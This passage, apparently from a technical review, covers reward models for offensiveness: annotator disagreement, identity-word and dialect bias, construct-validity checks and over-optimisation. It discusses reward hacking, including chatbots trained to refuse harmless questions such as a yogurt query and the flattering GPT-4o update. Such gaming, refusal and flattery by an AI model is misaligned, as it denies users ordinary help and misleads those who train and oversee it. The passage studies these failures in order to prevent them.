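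The tests didn't cover offensiveness, and newer models may be better at finding the relevant statement among 200. The other problems would remain even if accuracy were perfect. Users would have to reveal their beliefs, and Ghate and colleagues warn that the same technique could push people towards an ideology. A personal score also isn't enough to decide what to do with a public post, because many people with different profiles will read it.

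### The majority, the people targeted, or a stated policy

The case for following the majority is that it gives every annotator equal weight, predicts what most readers will feel, and saves the developer from deciding whose feelings matter more. But the majority depends on whom the developer recruits. A developer who hires mostly in one country, or mostly people under thirty, has already given those people's feelings more weight. Annotators who would lose almost nothing by going without a joke can also outvote the people it hurts.

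Gordon and colleagues argue the opposite, that a toxicity jury might give a central place to women and Black people because harassers often target them. People who have been harassed may recognise an insult that others miss, and they bear most of the harm if it gets through. This seems the stronger argument when a text is plainly about one group, as the dementia joke is.

Giving the targeted group more seats is harder when several groups could claim to be the target. One comment in D3CODE asked whether growing support for same-sex marriage "change[s] God's law". A gay reader might feel attacked by the comment, and a devout reader might feel attacked if a chatbot refused to repeat it. Members of a targeted group also disagree. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) reports mixed attitudes within communities towards reclaimed slurs, which members use about themselves. Giving a group more seats therefore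 doesn't remove the need to combine its members' answers.

A stated policy avoids a vote on every text, and people can criticise it, which Röttger and colleagues value in written guidelines. But only a few people write the policy. The experts in DICES called 30 per cent of the conversations unsafe although most public raters called them safe, so an expert policy can be much stricter than public opinion.

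The best choice depends on what the score is for. A developer who wants to predict how users will react should use the users' own judgements, and should report scores for large groups separately as well as together. A developer deciding which replies to withhold is setting a rule for everyone, and a written policy is easier to defend, particularly if the people most affected helped to write it. Davani and colleagues are right that their data can't show one culture's answers to be more "correct" than another's, but a developer who trains on a single score still has to favour some answers.

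If a dataset keeps each annotator's answers, others can later change whose judgements the score represents. Many datasets make this difficult. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that 48 of them settled disagreements by simple majority and nine threw out the disputed texts. More than half gave no information about who the annotators were, and only seven recorded whether annotators had prior experience with matters such as online abuse. Without that information, nobody can check how people who have been targets of abuse judged the texts.

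## What the score responds to besides offensiveness

Ruddit's annotators found "You look like a lesbian mechanic who has a shell collection" fairly offensive. A reward model might also score the sentence highly, but only because it contains the word "lesbian". This can be tested by scoring "My neighbour is a lesbian mechanic who has a shell collection", which insults nobody. If the score stays high, the model is responding to words the two sentences share rather than to the insult.

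Whether the score responds to anything besides offensiveness is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the property it claims to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers use noisy survey questions to measure things like personality traits (Kearns, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2025). *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) classes random errors, which make repeated measurements inconsistent, as failures of reliability and systematic errors as failures of validity. If a word adds two points to the score of every text containing it, the error is systematic, so hiring more annotators wouldn't remove it.

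*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) describes how a measurement can go wrong when it relies on a stand-in. Some American healthcare models selected patients for extra help by predicting the cost of their care, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally sick white patients, and only 18 per cent of the patients one model selected were Black. The paper divides construct validity into seven aspects and treats it as a matter of degree. Four of these aspects lead to practical checks on an offensiveness score.

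### Four checks

The first check, for content validity, is whether the score covers the whole attribute, including insults without rude words. Suppose the skater posts a video of her first lap. "You look almost like someone who can skate" should score higher than both "You look much steadier than last week" and "That was bloody brilliant", which contains a swear word but no insult. A developer needs many such comparisons, and should have annotators confirm the order in each, because their writer may have an unusual sense of what is rude.

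Discriminant validity means that the score doesn't follow other properties more closely than it should. Some correlation is legitimate. If a dataset contains many insults aimed at lesbians, comments that mention lesbians will be more offensive on average, and a good score will reflect that. A test for discriminant validity therefore has to hold everything else fixed, for example by checking that "My neighbour is a lesbian mechanic who has a shell collection" gets about the same score as "My neighbour is a retired mechanic who has a shell collection".

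The developer tests convergent validity by comparing the score with other measures of the same attribute. A reward model should score the insult about the mechanic as more offensive than "Truly gave me a smile", as Ruddit does. But a model that reacts only to the word "lesbian" would also pass this check. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure gives a false sense of security, since both measures may have the same fault.

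Finally, the score should predict outcomes that are related to offensiveness but were not used in training. This is called predictive validity. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable content that would make someone want to leave a conversation, so a developer can check whether people leave. If users who read "You look almost like someone who can skate" stay as long as users who read the kinder reply, that is weak evidence against the score. Predicting more annotators' choices is a different test, because the model was trained on choices of the same kind.

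### Identity words in toxicity classifiers

Most of the early evidence about irrelevant cues comes from toxicity classifiers, which learn from yes/no labels. Perspective API tended to give higher toxicity scores to comments containing words such as "woman" and "gay". *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti, 2020) attributes this to training data in which people often mentioned these groups disrespectfully. Websites using these scores could remove harmless comments that members of those groups make about themselves. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "She makes me happy to be gay", which a classifier may label abusive because of its last word.

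According to *SS-BERT* (2021), Dixon and colleagues found in 2018 that identity words were much more common in toxic comments than in non-toxic ones, and argued that the classifier had learned to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity.

Comparisons can teach a reward model the same thing. Imagine 100 training pairs, each made up of an insult and a harmless text, in which the annotator always picks the insult as more offensive:

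| Which text mentions gay people | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Only the insult | 45 |
| Only the harmless text | 5 |
| Both or neither | 50 |

A model that could detect only the word "gay" would fit these pairs best by adding about 2.2 to the score of every text that contains it. When only one text in a pair has the word, the model would then give that text a 90 per cent chance of being judged more offensive, which matches the data, where it was judged more offensive in 45 of 50 such pairs.

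Even after a model learns to recognise insults, it keeps using the cue. Suppose a simple model's score is a weighted sum of two features, "contains an insult" and "contains the word gay", with both weights starting at zero. In the first training step, all 100 pairs raise the weight on insults. Only 45 pairs raise the weight on "gay", and 5 lower it, so it rises 40 per cent as fast. With more training, the weight on insults keeps growing and the weight on "gay" approaches 1.1. At that weight, the model predicts that 75 per cent of annotators would find a harmless sentence more offensive with the word than without it.

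This happens because the Bradley-Terry loss falls whenever the model becomes more confident in a correct answer, whether that confidence comes from an insult to a group or only a mention of it. Only the five pairs in which the harmless text mentions gay people discourage the model from treating the mention as a sign of offensiveness.

Later work found that better language models alone did not solve the problem. *SS-BERT* reports that classifiers built on BERT, a language model that takes account of the words around each word, still relied too much on identity words and too little on context.

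A classifier's measured bias can depend on the cut-off score above which it flags a comment. If harmless comments about gay people score 0.6 and other harmless comments score 0.2, a classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 wrongly flags all the comments about gay people and none of the others. With a cut-off of 0.7 it flags neither group, so the bias doesn't show. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* proposes measures that don't depend on a cut-off and introduces a set of 450,000 comments labelled with the identities they mention.

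### African American English

The score can also respond to dialect. Sap and colleagues (2019) reported racial bias in toxicity detection. According to *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025), they found that tweets in African American English were more likely to be labelled "offensive". Some of the bias is in the labels, so a model can reproduce it even if it predicts its annotators perfectly.

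Mire and colleagues looked for a similar bias in 17 reward models for general quality. They took 1,843 comparisons from RewardBench and used grammar and spelling rules to translate them from mainstream English into African American English. Every model then agreed less often with the original preferences, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. In one case, a model correctly favoured a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but favoured a reply that gave out a PIN when the translated prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

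All 17 models also scored the mainstream versions of replies higher than the translated ones, even when the prompt was in African American English. But people who checked the spelling rules had rated the results only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so clumsy writing may partly explain the lower scores.

A second test supports that doubt. Mire and colleagues scored 2,365 human-written texts in African American English, mostly tweets, and human translations of them into mainstream English. Six models scored the translations higher, nine scored the originals higher, and two showed no clear difference. Tweets without a prompt are unlike the texts that reward models usually score, so this test isn't decisive either. The evidence that reward models are less accurate on the dialect is stronger than the evidence that they score it lower, and neither result measures offensiveness directly.

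### Scoring every one-word answer

The tests so far start with a cue that somebody already suspects of affecting the score. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) searched without one. They had each reward model score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word, part of a word or another short string, such as an emoji or a piece of code. The models had vocabularies of about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

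The ten models were all open, had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and ranked highly on RewardBench. They all started from Google's Gemma 2 or a version of Meta's Llama 3. They were general preference models, so a high score meant a good answer, and none was trained specifically to measure offensiveness.

One developer trained two reward models on the same comparisons, one based on Gemma and the other on Llama, and they scored words very differently. The Gemma model gave its highest scores to words like "love" and "wonder", and its lowest to slurs, profanities and words for violence. The Llama model gave its highest score to "freedom", and most of its lowest scores went to fragments of code. Swapping one reward model for another may therefore change what a chatbot learns, even if both do well on the same benchmark.

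The scores also depended on how Christian and colleagues framed the question. When they asked for the best thing ever, the models distinguished more finely between positive words than between negative ones. When they asked for the worst thing, this reversed on average, but in only five of the ten models. Code fragments scored badly as answers to both questions and evasive answers such as "depends" scored well on both, so the models didn't treat "best" and "worst" as simple opposites.

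Christian and colleagues suggest that asking annotators which reply is better may make reward models less sensitive to differences between bad replies. If so, it may be better to ask which reply is more offensive. But they varied the question given to the reward model, not the one given to annotators, so they haven't shown that this would help.

Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. Positive words are also more common, so Christian and colleagues repeated the analysis, adjusting for how positive each word was. The effect remained significant in eight models for "worst", but in only five for "greatest" and two for "best". An offensiveness model with the same fault could score a familiar insult as more offensive than an equally nasty but unusual one.

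The most worrying results concern identity groups. The Llama-based model gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score in its vocabulary, below "jihadists". A low score isn't proof of bias, since nobody would expect the word to be a good answer to the question, and many people dislike it as a term for gay people. It is harder to explain why it scored below almost every meaningless fragment of code.

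Christian and colleagues also compared the models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. The site had collected 1.8 million choices from 12,515 users about more than 7,000 people, objects and ideas. "Black people" came about 200th in the human ranking but averaged about 6,600th in the models' rankings. Because the phrase is neutral, its low ranking is better evidence than the rankings of single words. But the visitors weren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures and were asked a slightly different question than the models were.

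A search for the lowest-scoring answers of two or three tokens found "Jews" for both the "greatest" and the "worst" question. That answer should score low for the "worst" question, but the two results together suggest that the model penalised the mention of Jews regardless of the question.

Christian and colleagues suggest that the likely cause is that training data for harmlessness mention these groups mostly in rejected replies. This is the same mechanism as in the 100 pairs above, but nobody could confirm it here because developers had documented their training data too poorly.

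### Training data or the starting model

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) tested the role of the data more directly in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*. They trained reward models on public comparisons, then put a short statement such as "I am a woman" in front of replies. This is a counterfactual test, which changes only one feature of a text.

One experiment used answers from a Reddit legal advice forum, with readers' votes as the preferences. When two copies of an answer differed only in starting with "I am a woman" or "I am a man", the model scored the woman's version higher about 90 per cent of the time. The model's scores normally matched readers' preferences on 79 per cent of pairs, but this fell to about 61 per cent when only the answer readers had rated lower began with "I am a woman". People rarely start legal advice this way, so the test shows how much the cue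 can change a score, rather than how often it does in practice.

Before training, the underlying language models ranked the statements differently. After training on the Reddit data, every model that Kumar and colleagues compared scored "I am a woman" above "I am a man". They left the smallest model out of this comparison. They conclude that the bias comes mainly from the training data. The effect was much weaker for models trained on the harmlessness comparisons from Bai and colleagues, which are the most closely related of these data to offensiveness.

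Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that the score also depends on the starting model. To follow up the contrast between "love" and "freedom", they trained reward models from Gemma and Llama on identical comparisons. The Gemma versions ranked words about relationships higher, and the Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement higher. With one set of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Largely removing the gap took about 100,000 comparisons or more, and a similar gap involving a third starting model, Qwen, remained even then.

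The two findings are compatible because comparisons can give every model the same new bias, as the Reddit votes did, while leaving part of an older one in place. Bai and colleagues had only about 44,000 comparisons for harmfulness, so a developer with an offensiveness dataset of that size should expect some influence from the starting model. The developer could find it with little extra work by training two different starting models on the same data and looking for texts they score differently.

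### Reducing the bias

Dixon and colleagues dealt with identity words by adding non-toxic comments that contained them to the training data. For comparisons, the equivalent is to add pairs in which only the harmless text mentions the group. In the example with 100 pairs, adding 40 of these would make them as numerous as the pairs in which only the offensive text mentions gay people, and the weight on "gay" would fall to zero. Adding pairs in which both texts mention gay people wouldn't have this effect, because the word adds the same amount to both scores.

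When suitable texts are scarce, a developer can give the existing ones more weight. Zhang and colleagues do this for classifiers, choosing the weights so that identity words no longer predict the label. Their method needs a list of identity words but no new annotations, and they report that it reduced the bias without much loss of accuracy. In the example, counting each of the five exceptional pairs nine times would balance the other 45. But any mistake or oddity in those five pairs would also count nine times.

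Kumar and colleagues instead made three copies of each training pair and put randomly chosen identity statements in front of the replies, keeping the original preference. The statements then had much less effect on accuracy, and the model no longer clearly scored one gender's statement above the other's. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Training with statements about gender also reduced the effect of statements about race, though less than training with statements about race did. As a side effect, the model gave higher scores to replies with no identity statement, which could penalise people for mentioning who they are.

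The developer can also train on counterfactual pairs directly. They take a harmless sentence, add or remove the identity word, and record the pair twice, once with each version labelled as the more offensive. The combined loss on the two records is lowest when both versions have the same score. Adding 100 of these pairs to the example would cut the weight on "gay" from 2.2 to 0.3 in a model that can detect only the word. In a model that can also recognise insults, the weight would eventually fall to zero, because the insults alone would explain the original comparisons.

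These methods all require the developer to know the cue in advance. Balancing the data also may not remove all of the cue's effect. Christian and colleagues note that reward models often still favour longer replies after developers have balanced the data for length.

Giving the model more information can improve its accuracy without making it fairer. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave reward models each reply's length, toxicity score, and similarity to the prompt, along with an indicator of refusal. Performance rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But if the toxicity score comes from a classifier that rates text as too toxic when it contains the word "gay", the reward model may learn the same bias.

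Counterfactual methods also assume that the swap doesn't change how offensive the text is, which isn't always true. A stranger who asks a woman "Did your husband have to explain the rules to you?" is playing on a stereotype about women. Asking a man the same question about his wife doesn't play on that stereotype, so a model trained to give both versions the same score would be wrong about at least one of them. Before adding swapped pairs to the training data, a developer should ask annotators whether the swap changes how offensive the text is, and keep only the pairs where it doesn't.

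## What happens when a system is trained to lower the score

A reward model that overrates the offensiveness of harmless remarks about gay people does limited damage if a developer uses it only to measure a chatbot, because the chatbot's average score will be a little too high. But if the developer trains the chatbot to lower that score, the chatbot will learn to avoid talking about gay people.

Other errors can have a similar effect, because choosing the replies with the lowest offensiveness scores favours those whose scores are too low. So even if the errors average out to zero, a score has to be more accurate when a system is trained to lower it than when it is only used to measure offensiveness.

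Suppose the policy writes sixteen replies to the skater, and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward, which is the negative of the offensiveness score. Each reward is the reply's true inoffensiveness plus an error. These are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the reward has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of sixteen draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen reply has an average reward of 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. Half of the variance comes from error, so half of this gain does too, and the chosen reply's true inoffensiveness is on average only 1.25 points above the mean.

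If the developer had averaged the rewards of all sixteen replies, the errors would mostly have cancelled. Choosing the best one makes the improvement look twice as large as it is. This is a simple case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general formula. The share of the apparent gain that is real equals the variance of true quality divided by the total variance. If true quality had a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 3, only a quarter of the gain would be real.

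Choosing among the sixteen replies was still worthwhile, since even a score with no errors would have gained only 1.77 points. Choosing from 1,000 replies instead raises the true gain to 2.29 points. Errors like these explain why training improves outputs less than expected, but not why it sometimes makes them worse.

### Rare but very large errors

Now suppose that the score is exactly right for 999 replies in 1,000. The other one contains something the reward model misjudges, such as an insult in a language it handles poorly, and its score is 100 to 1,000 points too low. These misjudged replies are no better or worse than average, but if the developer draws one of them, it gets the lowest score, however good the others are.

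| Replies to choose from | True gain with ordinary errors | Chance that a misjudged reply wins | True gain with rare, large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.6% | 1.74 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 9.5% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | almost 100% | 0.00 |

When there are only a few replies to choose from, the score with rare errors works better because it is usually exact. As the number of replies grows, the true gain rises, peaks and falls back to nothing, while the reward keeps rising.

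*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. In its model, the reward is true utility plus an independent error, and a developer accepts only outputs whose reward exceeds some threshold. The effect of raising the threshold depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, which means that the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. If the error's tail is heavy enough compared with that of utility, raising the threshold eventually brings average utility back to where it started, because a very high reward nearly always comes from a huge error rather than a very good output. If the error's tail is light enough and utility has no upper limit, average utility rises without limit.

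To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined the rewards that two open reward models gave to thousands of texts. Rewards for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot were roughly normally distributed, so they had light tails. Rewards for random strings of tokens were harder to classify for one of the models. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors, but samples of this size contain little information about one-in-a-million texts. The theory's reassuring result for light-tailed errors also assumes that error is unrelated to utility, which Kwa and colleagues say seems to be false in practice.

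### A low average error is not enough

Checking a reward model on texts it wasn't trained on may not reveal this problem. In the example, the check would favour the wrong score. The score with rare errors orders 99.9 per cent of random pairs correctly, compared with 75 per cent for the score with ordinary errors, but it is the one that fails when the developer chooses from 10,000 replies.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) that for any fixed average error above zero, there are realistic collections of texts on which a reward model can be that accurate and still lead to a bad policy. The average weights each text by how common it is in the data. A vile reply that makes up one text in a million adds almost nothing to the average, even if its score is badly wrong, but a policy trained on the score may learn to produce it every time.

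They also prove that, for any given collection of texts, a low enough average error does guarantee a good policy, but the error has to be so low that the result gives developers little practical assurance. To rule out a 10-point error on a one-in-a-million text, the average error has to be below 0.00001 points, and the exact wording of a fifty-word reply is usually far rarer than one in a million.

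### Measuring over-optimisation

Finding where the true gain peaks requires reliable human judgements at many stages of training, which would be very expensive. Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to compare pairs of replies to general instructions, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the results. Finally, they optimised a policy against a smaller model's score and tracked the gold score.

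The gold score first rose and then fell. Two formulas fit the curves well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original, the gain in gold score is

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d),

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. Roughly, α describes how fast the score helps at first, and β how fast its faults catch up. Gao and colleagues suggest that ordinary noise, as in the selection example, lowers α, while β mostly comes from texts unlike those in the training data.

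For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the entire gain is lost at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the entire gain is lost at about 2.7 times that distance. The score therefore declines more gently after the peak with reinforcement learning.

The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.8 for the best of sixteen replies and only about 10 for the best of 60,000, because each further increase requires sampling many more replies. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to 60,000 and found that it still held. That test makes the formula more convincing than if they had only fitted it to results they already had.

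Larger reward models had a smaller β and reached a higher peak. More comparisons also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same ones four times gave no improvement. Larger policies gained less from the training, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence as those of smaller policies.

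The gold model is also the main weakness of the experiment. Its labels don't contain the errors that human annotators make when they are tired or miss a joke, and it probably makes some of the same errors as the smaller models, which have the same basic design. Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up leaves out the gap between what annotators choose and what people really want. With human annotators, this gap adds a second source of over-optimisation. None of the experiments measured offensiveness, so the shape of the curves is more likely than the numbers to hold for offensiveness models.

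Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimisation in these methods too, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but so did a simple quadratic in d, so the exact formula matters less than the rise and fall in quality. Correcting for the length of replies didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse.

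### How much more data helps

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, which Gao and colleagues had left without a formula. M comparisons involve at most 2M different texts, and in the paper's model a developer knows nothing about the quality of any other text. At most, the comparisons can help the developer pick the best of those 2M texts. As in the selection example, the best of N draws from a normal distribution rises only as the square root of the logarithm of N, so the gain can't grow faster than the square root of the logarithm of M.

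By this rule, 500 times as many comparisons would raise the best possible gain by only about 40 per cent. Real reward models also learn about texts that nobody has compared, so Aouad and colleagues tested the rule. They trained smaller models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons supplied by a reward model with 70 billion parameters. They then chose replies from 8,192 candidates for each of 128 new prompts and recorded the peak gain for each amount of data.

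For the smallest reward model, the predicted curve explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks. A plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent, which is too close to tell which curve is right, and it fitted very slightly better when the judgements were noisy. The predicted curve fitted clearly better for the larger models. Both curves flatten quickly, and more optimistic curves fitted much worse. A gain proportional to the number of comparisons, for example, explained only 57 per cent.

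This limits what a developer working on offensiveness can expect from buying more of the same data. But Aouad and colleagues found each peak by looking at the 70-billion-parameter model's scores, which no real developer could do. They also selected or reweighted existing replies rather than training a policy.

### Toxicity scores after detoxification

The human evidence closest to offensiveness concerns toxicity. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tried to make a language model less toxic by removing toxic documents from its training data, steering its choice of words as it wrote, and filtering its outputs. The filter was almost best-of-n with n = 4. It drew up to four continuations of a prompt and kept the first that a classifier labeled safe, or the one with the lowest toxicity score if none was labeled safe.

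Perspective API scored the results. Before the changes, the model wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for 44 per cent of non-toxic prompts and 87 per cent of toxic ones. With all three methods together, these figures fell to 1 and 8 per cent.

Annotators then judged 300 continuations from each version. Their average toxicity ratings fell too, largely in step with the automatic score, so the improvement was real. But annotators often disagreed with the high scores that some texts still got after strong detoxification.

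Suppose 100 of a model's outputs get high toxicity scores, of which 80 are toxic and 20 are false alarms. A filter that is good at spotting real toxicity removes 72 of the toxic texts but only 4 of the false alarms. That leaves 24 high-scoring texts, of which 8 are toxic. The share of high-scoring texts that are toxic has fallen from 80 per cent to about 33 per cent, although neither the scoring model nor the annotators have changed.

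In this example the score overstates the remaining problem, unlike in the selection example, where it made the outputs look better than they were. A developer who sees 24 high scores may continue detoxifying the model, even though two thirds of the texts left to remove are harmless. Welbl and colleagues conclude that high scores are of limited use as a guide to further detoxification. They also found that detoxification made the models worse at predicting text, especially texts by and about marginalised groups, including positive ones.

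Welbl and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, and their classifiers learned from labels rather than comparisons. Reinforcement learning can push a policy further from its starting point than choosing among four continuations can, so these results may understate the problem.

### Refusing to answer

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trained chatbots to follow instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Separate reward models scored harmlessness and helpfulness. For one set of chatbots, both reward models were trained on Bai and colleagues' comparisons. When the instruction put most of the weight on harmlessness, these chatbots refused harmless questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?"

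The harmlessness model used in training gave these refusals good scores, but a second harmlessness model, not used in training, gave them bad ones. The policies with the most weight on harmlessness therefore did worse on both harmlessness and helpfulness when new reward models scored them. This happened with every training method that Lee and colleagues compared, which suggests that the problem was the reward model rather than any one method.

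A likely explanation is that in the hostile conversations in Bai and colleagues' data, a refusal was usually the less harmful of the two replies, so a reward model could learn that refusing is good whatever the question. Lee and colleagues didn't see this problem when they used another dataset, BeaverTails, and say that refusing is the correct response to its prompts. But one of those prompts was a question about which animals a person can hunt for fun, and the chatbot refused to answer it when told to be entirely harmless. With equal weights, it listed some animals and advised checking local laws.

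The scores in this case came from reward models rather than people, and the second model could also be flawed. But refusing to discuss yogurt seems unlikely to protect anyone.

Even a perfectly accurate offensiveness score would reward refusals, because a refusal is usually inoffensive. Collecting more comparisons for offensiveness would not fix that, so the developer also has to reward something else, such as helpfulness.

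Training a model to raise the score can also cause problems. In *Reverse Constitutional AI*, Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for toxicity, and its text became less coherent, according to an AI judge.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

Over-optimisation has also affected a product in public use. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because the chatbot had become excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that, among other changes, it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, and OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

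The model did well on the usual automatic tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release checked for flattery, and the company released the model.

This is a company's account of its own mistake, and several changes happened at once, so it can't show how much the ratings contributed. It does show that using real people's judgements isn't a complete defence. The ratings reflected what users liked in a single reply, but that was a poor guide to what they wanted from a chatbot. A policy trained to be inoffensive could easily go wrong in the same way, for example by telling the skater that she'll be jumping by Christmas, which would offend nobody but might get her hurt.

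### Keeping the policy close to the original

The usual safeguard is to subtract a penalty from the reward, proportional to the KL divergence of the policy being trained from the original policy. The reward model was trained on the original policy's outputs, so it should be most reliable on similar outputs.

Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail completely if the reward has a heavy tail. The policy can then reach any average reward with almost no KL divergence, by very occasionally producing outputs with enormous rewards. The table shows this for a policy that produces replies with an error of at least t more often, until they make up 1/t of its outputs. In each row, this change raises the average reward by at least one point. In the heavy-tailed case, the original chance of an error above t is 1/t². In the other case, the errors are normally distributed with a variance of 1.

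| Size of error, t | New share of outputs | KL divergence, heavy-tailed errors | KL divergence, normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.14 | 5 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.04 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.006 | 500 |

If the errors are normally distributed, larger errors are so much rarer that the penalty for making them common enough to matter keeps growing with their size. If the distribution has heavy tails, this penalty shrinks towards zero as the errors get larger, so it does nothing to stop the system from producing them.

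Kwa and colleagues searched for such outputs by looking for the strings of tokens that one reward model scored highest. The best string they found had a reward of 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary replies. The chatbot was so unlikely to write this string that using it for only 1 per cent of outputs would have added about 13 units of KL divergence, more than choosing the best of 60,000 replies, and raised the average reward by about 0.02. For that reward model, a KL penalty would have blocked the use of this string, though a stronger search might find a better one.

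A KL penalty is also weak against bad outputs that the original policy already produces fairly often. If the original chatbot refuses the yogurt question one time in a hundred, a chatbot that always refuses it has a KL divergence of log 100 = 4.6 from the original on that question. With the coefficient of 0.2 that Lee and colleagues used, this takes only 0.9 points off the reward. Their chatbots learned to refuse despite the penalty.

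In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. It only made the policy stop sooner, so ending the training early would have had the same result. They warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

### Stopping in time

Stopping early takes little effort, but the developer has to know when to stop. The reward keeps rising after true quality has peaked, so the developer can't use it to find the peak. The surest way to find it is to save copies of the policy during training and have people compare their outputs. Gao and colleagues' curves could reduce the number of comparisons needed, since a few early measurements might be enough to predict the peak, but somebody would first have to confirm that the curves hold for offensiveness.

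Aouad and colleagues offer a rule for choosing the limit on KL divergence in advance. It should grow in line with log(p × M), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all texts that could serve as answers to a given prompt. With Bai and colleagues' 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, this gives 10.7 if every text could answer every prompt, and 3.8 if only one in a thousand could. Nobody knows p for real prompts, so the rule is more useful for seeing how slowly the limit should rise as data accumulate than for setting it.

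### Using several reward models

A developer can train several reward models and average their scores, so that a bad reply does well only if most of the models err in its favor. In the selection example, averaging four models with independent errors would cut the variance of the error from 1 to 0.25. The true gain from choosing the best-scoring of sixteen replies would rise from 1.25 to 1.58, close to the maximum of 1.77.

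But models that learn from the same comparisons share some of their errors. If half of each model's error variance is common to all four, the gain is only 1.39, and even an unlimited number of models would raise it only to 1.44. If every annotator missed the same cruel joke, every model that learned from them will miss it too. Aouad and colleagues count such groups of models, called ensembles, among the methods that reduce over-optimisation. They also cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose subtitle states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Reward hacking means getting high scores by exploiting faults in the reward model.

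Another option is to keep one reward model out of training and use it only as a check, as Lee and colleagues did. Besides the refusals, this exposed a problem with one of the methods they compared, which had done well on the reward models used in training but fell far behind when new ones judged the same replies. The check stops being useful if developers choose between policies by its score too often, because repeated selection also optimises for that score.

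### Limiting the reward

Developers usually need a reply only to be inoffensive enough, so they can cap the reward at that point. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the extreme failure they describe. In the example with rare, large errors, a cap of 3 points would leave about 13 excellent replies and 10 misjudged ones tied for first place among 10,000. Picking one at random would give a true gain of about 1.9 on average, instead of zero.

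A constraint, such as the limit on average cost in *Safe RLHF*, works similarly. Once the policy reaches the limit, training no longer pushes it to lower the cost further, and refusing a harmless question reduces helpfulness for no benefit. This seems the most direct solution to the yogurt problem.

The limit still applies only to the predicted cost. Among replies that the cost model rates as equally acceptable, the policy will favour those with the highest helpfulness scores, including some whose harm the cost model has underrated. The helpfulness score also has errors, and it may be too high for flattering replies.

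### Asking people again

Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model on comparisons of the policy's latest outputs, which targets the errors the policy has begun to exploit. For example, if the skating replies have all turned into refusals or faint praise, annotators will see it.

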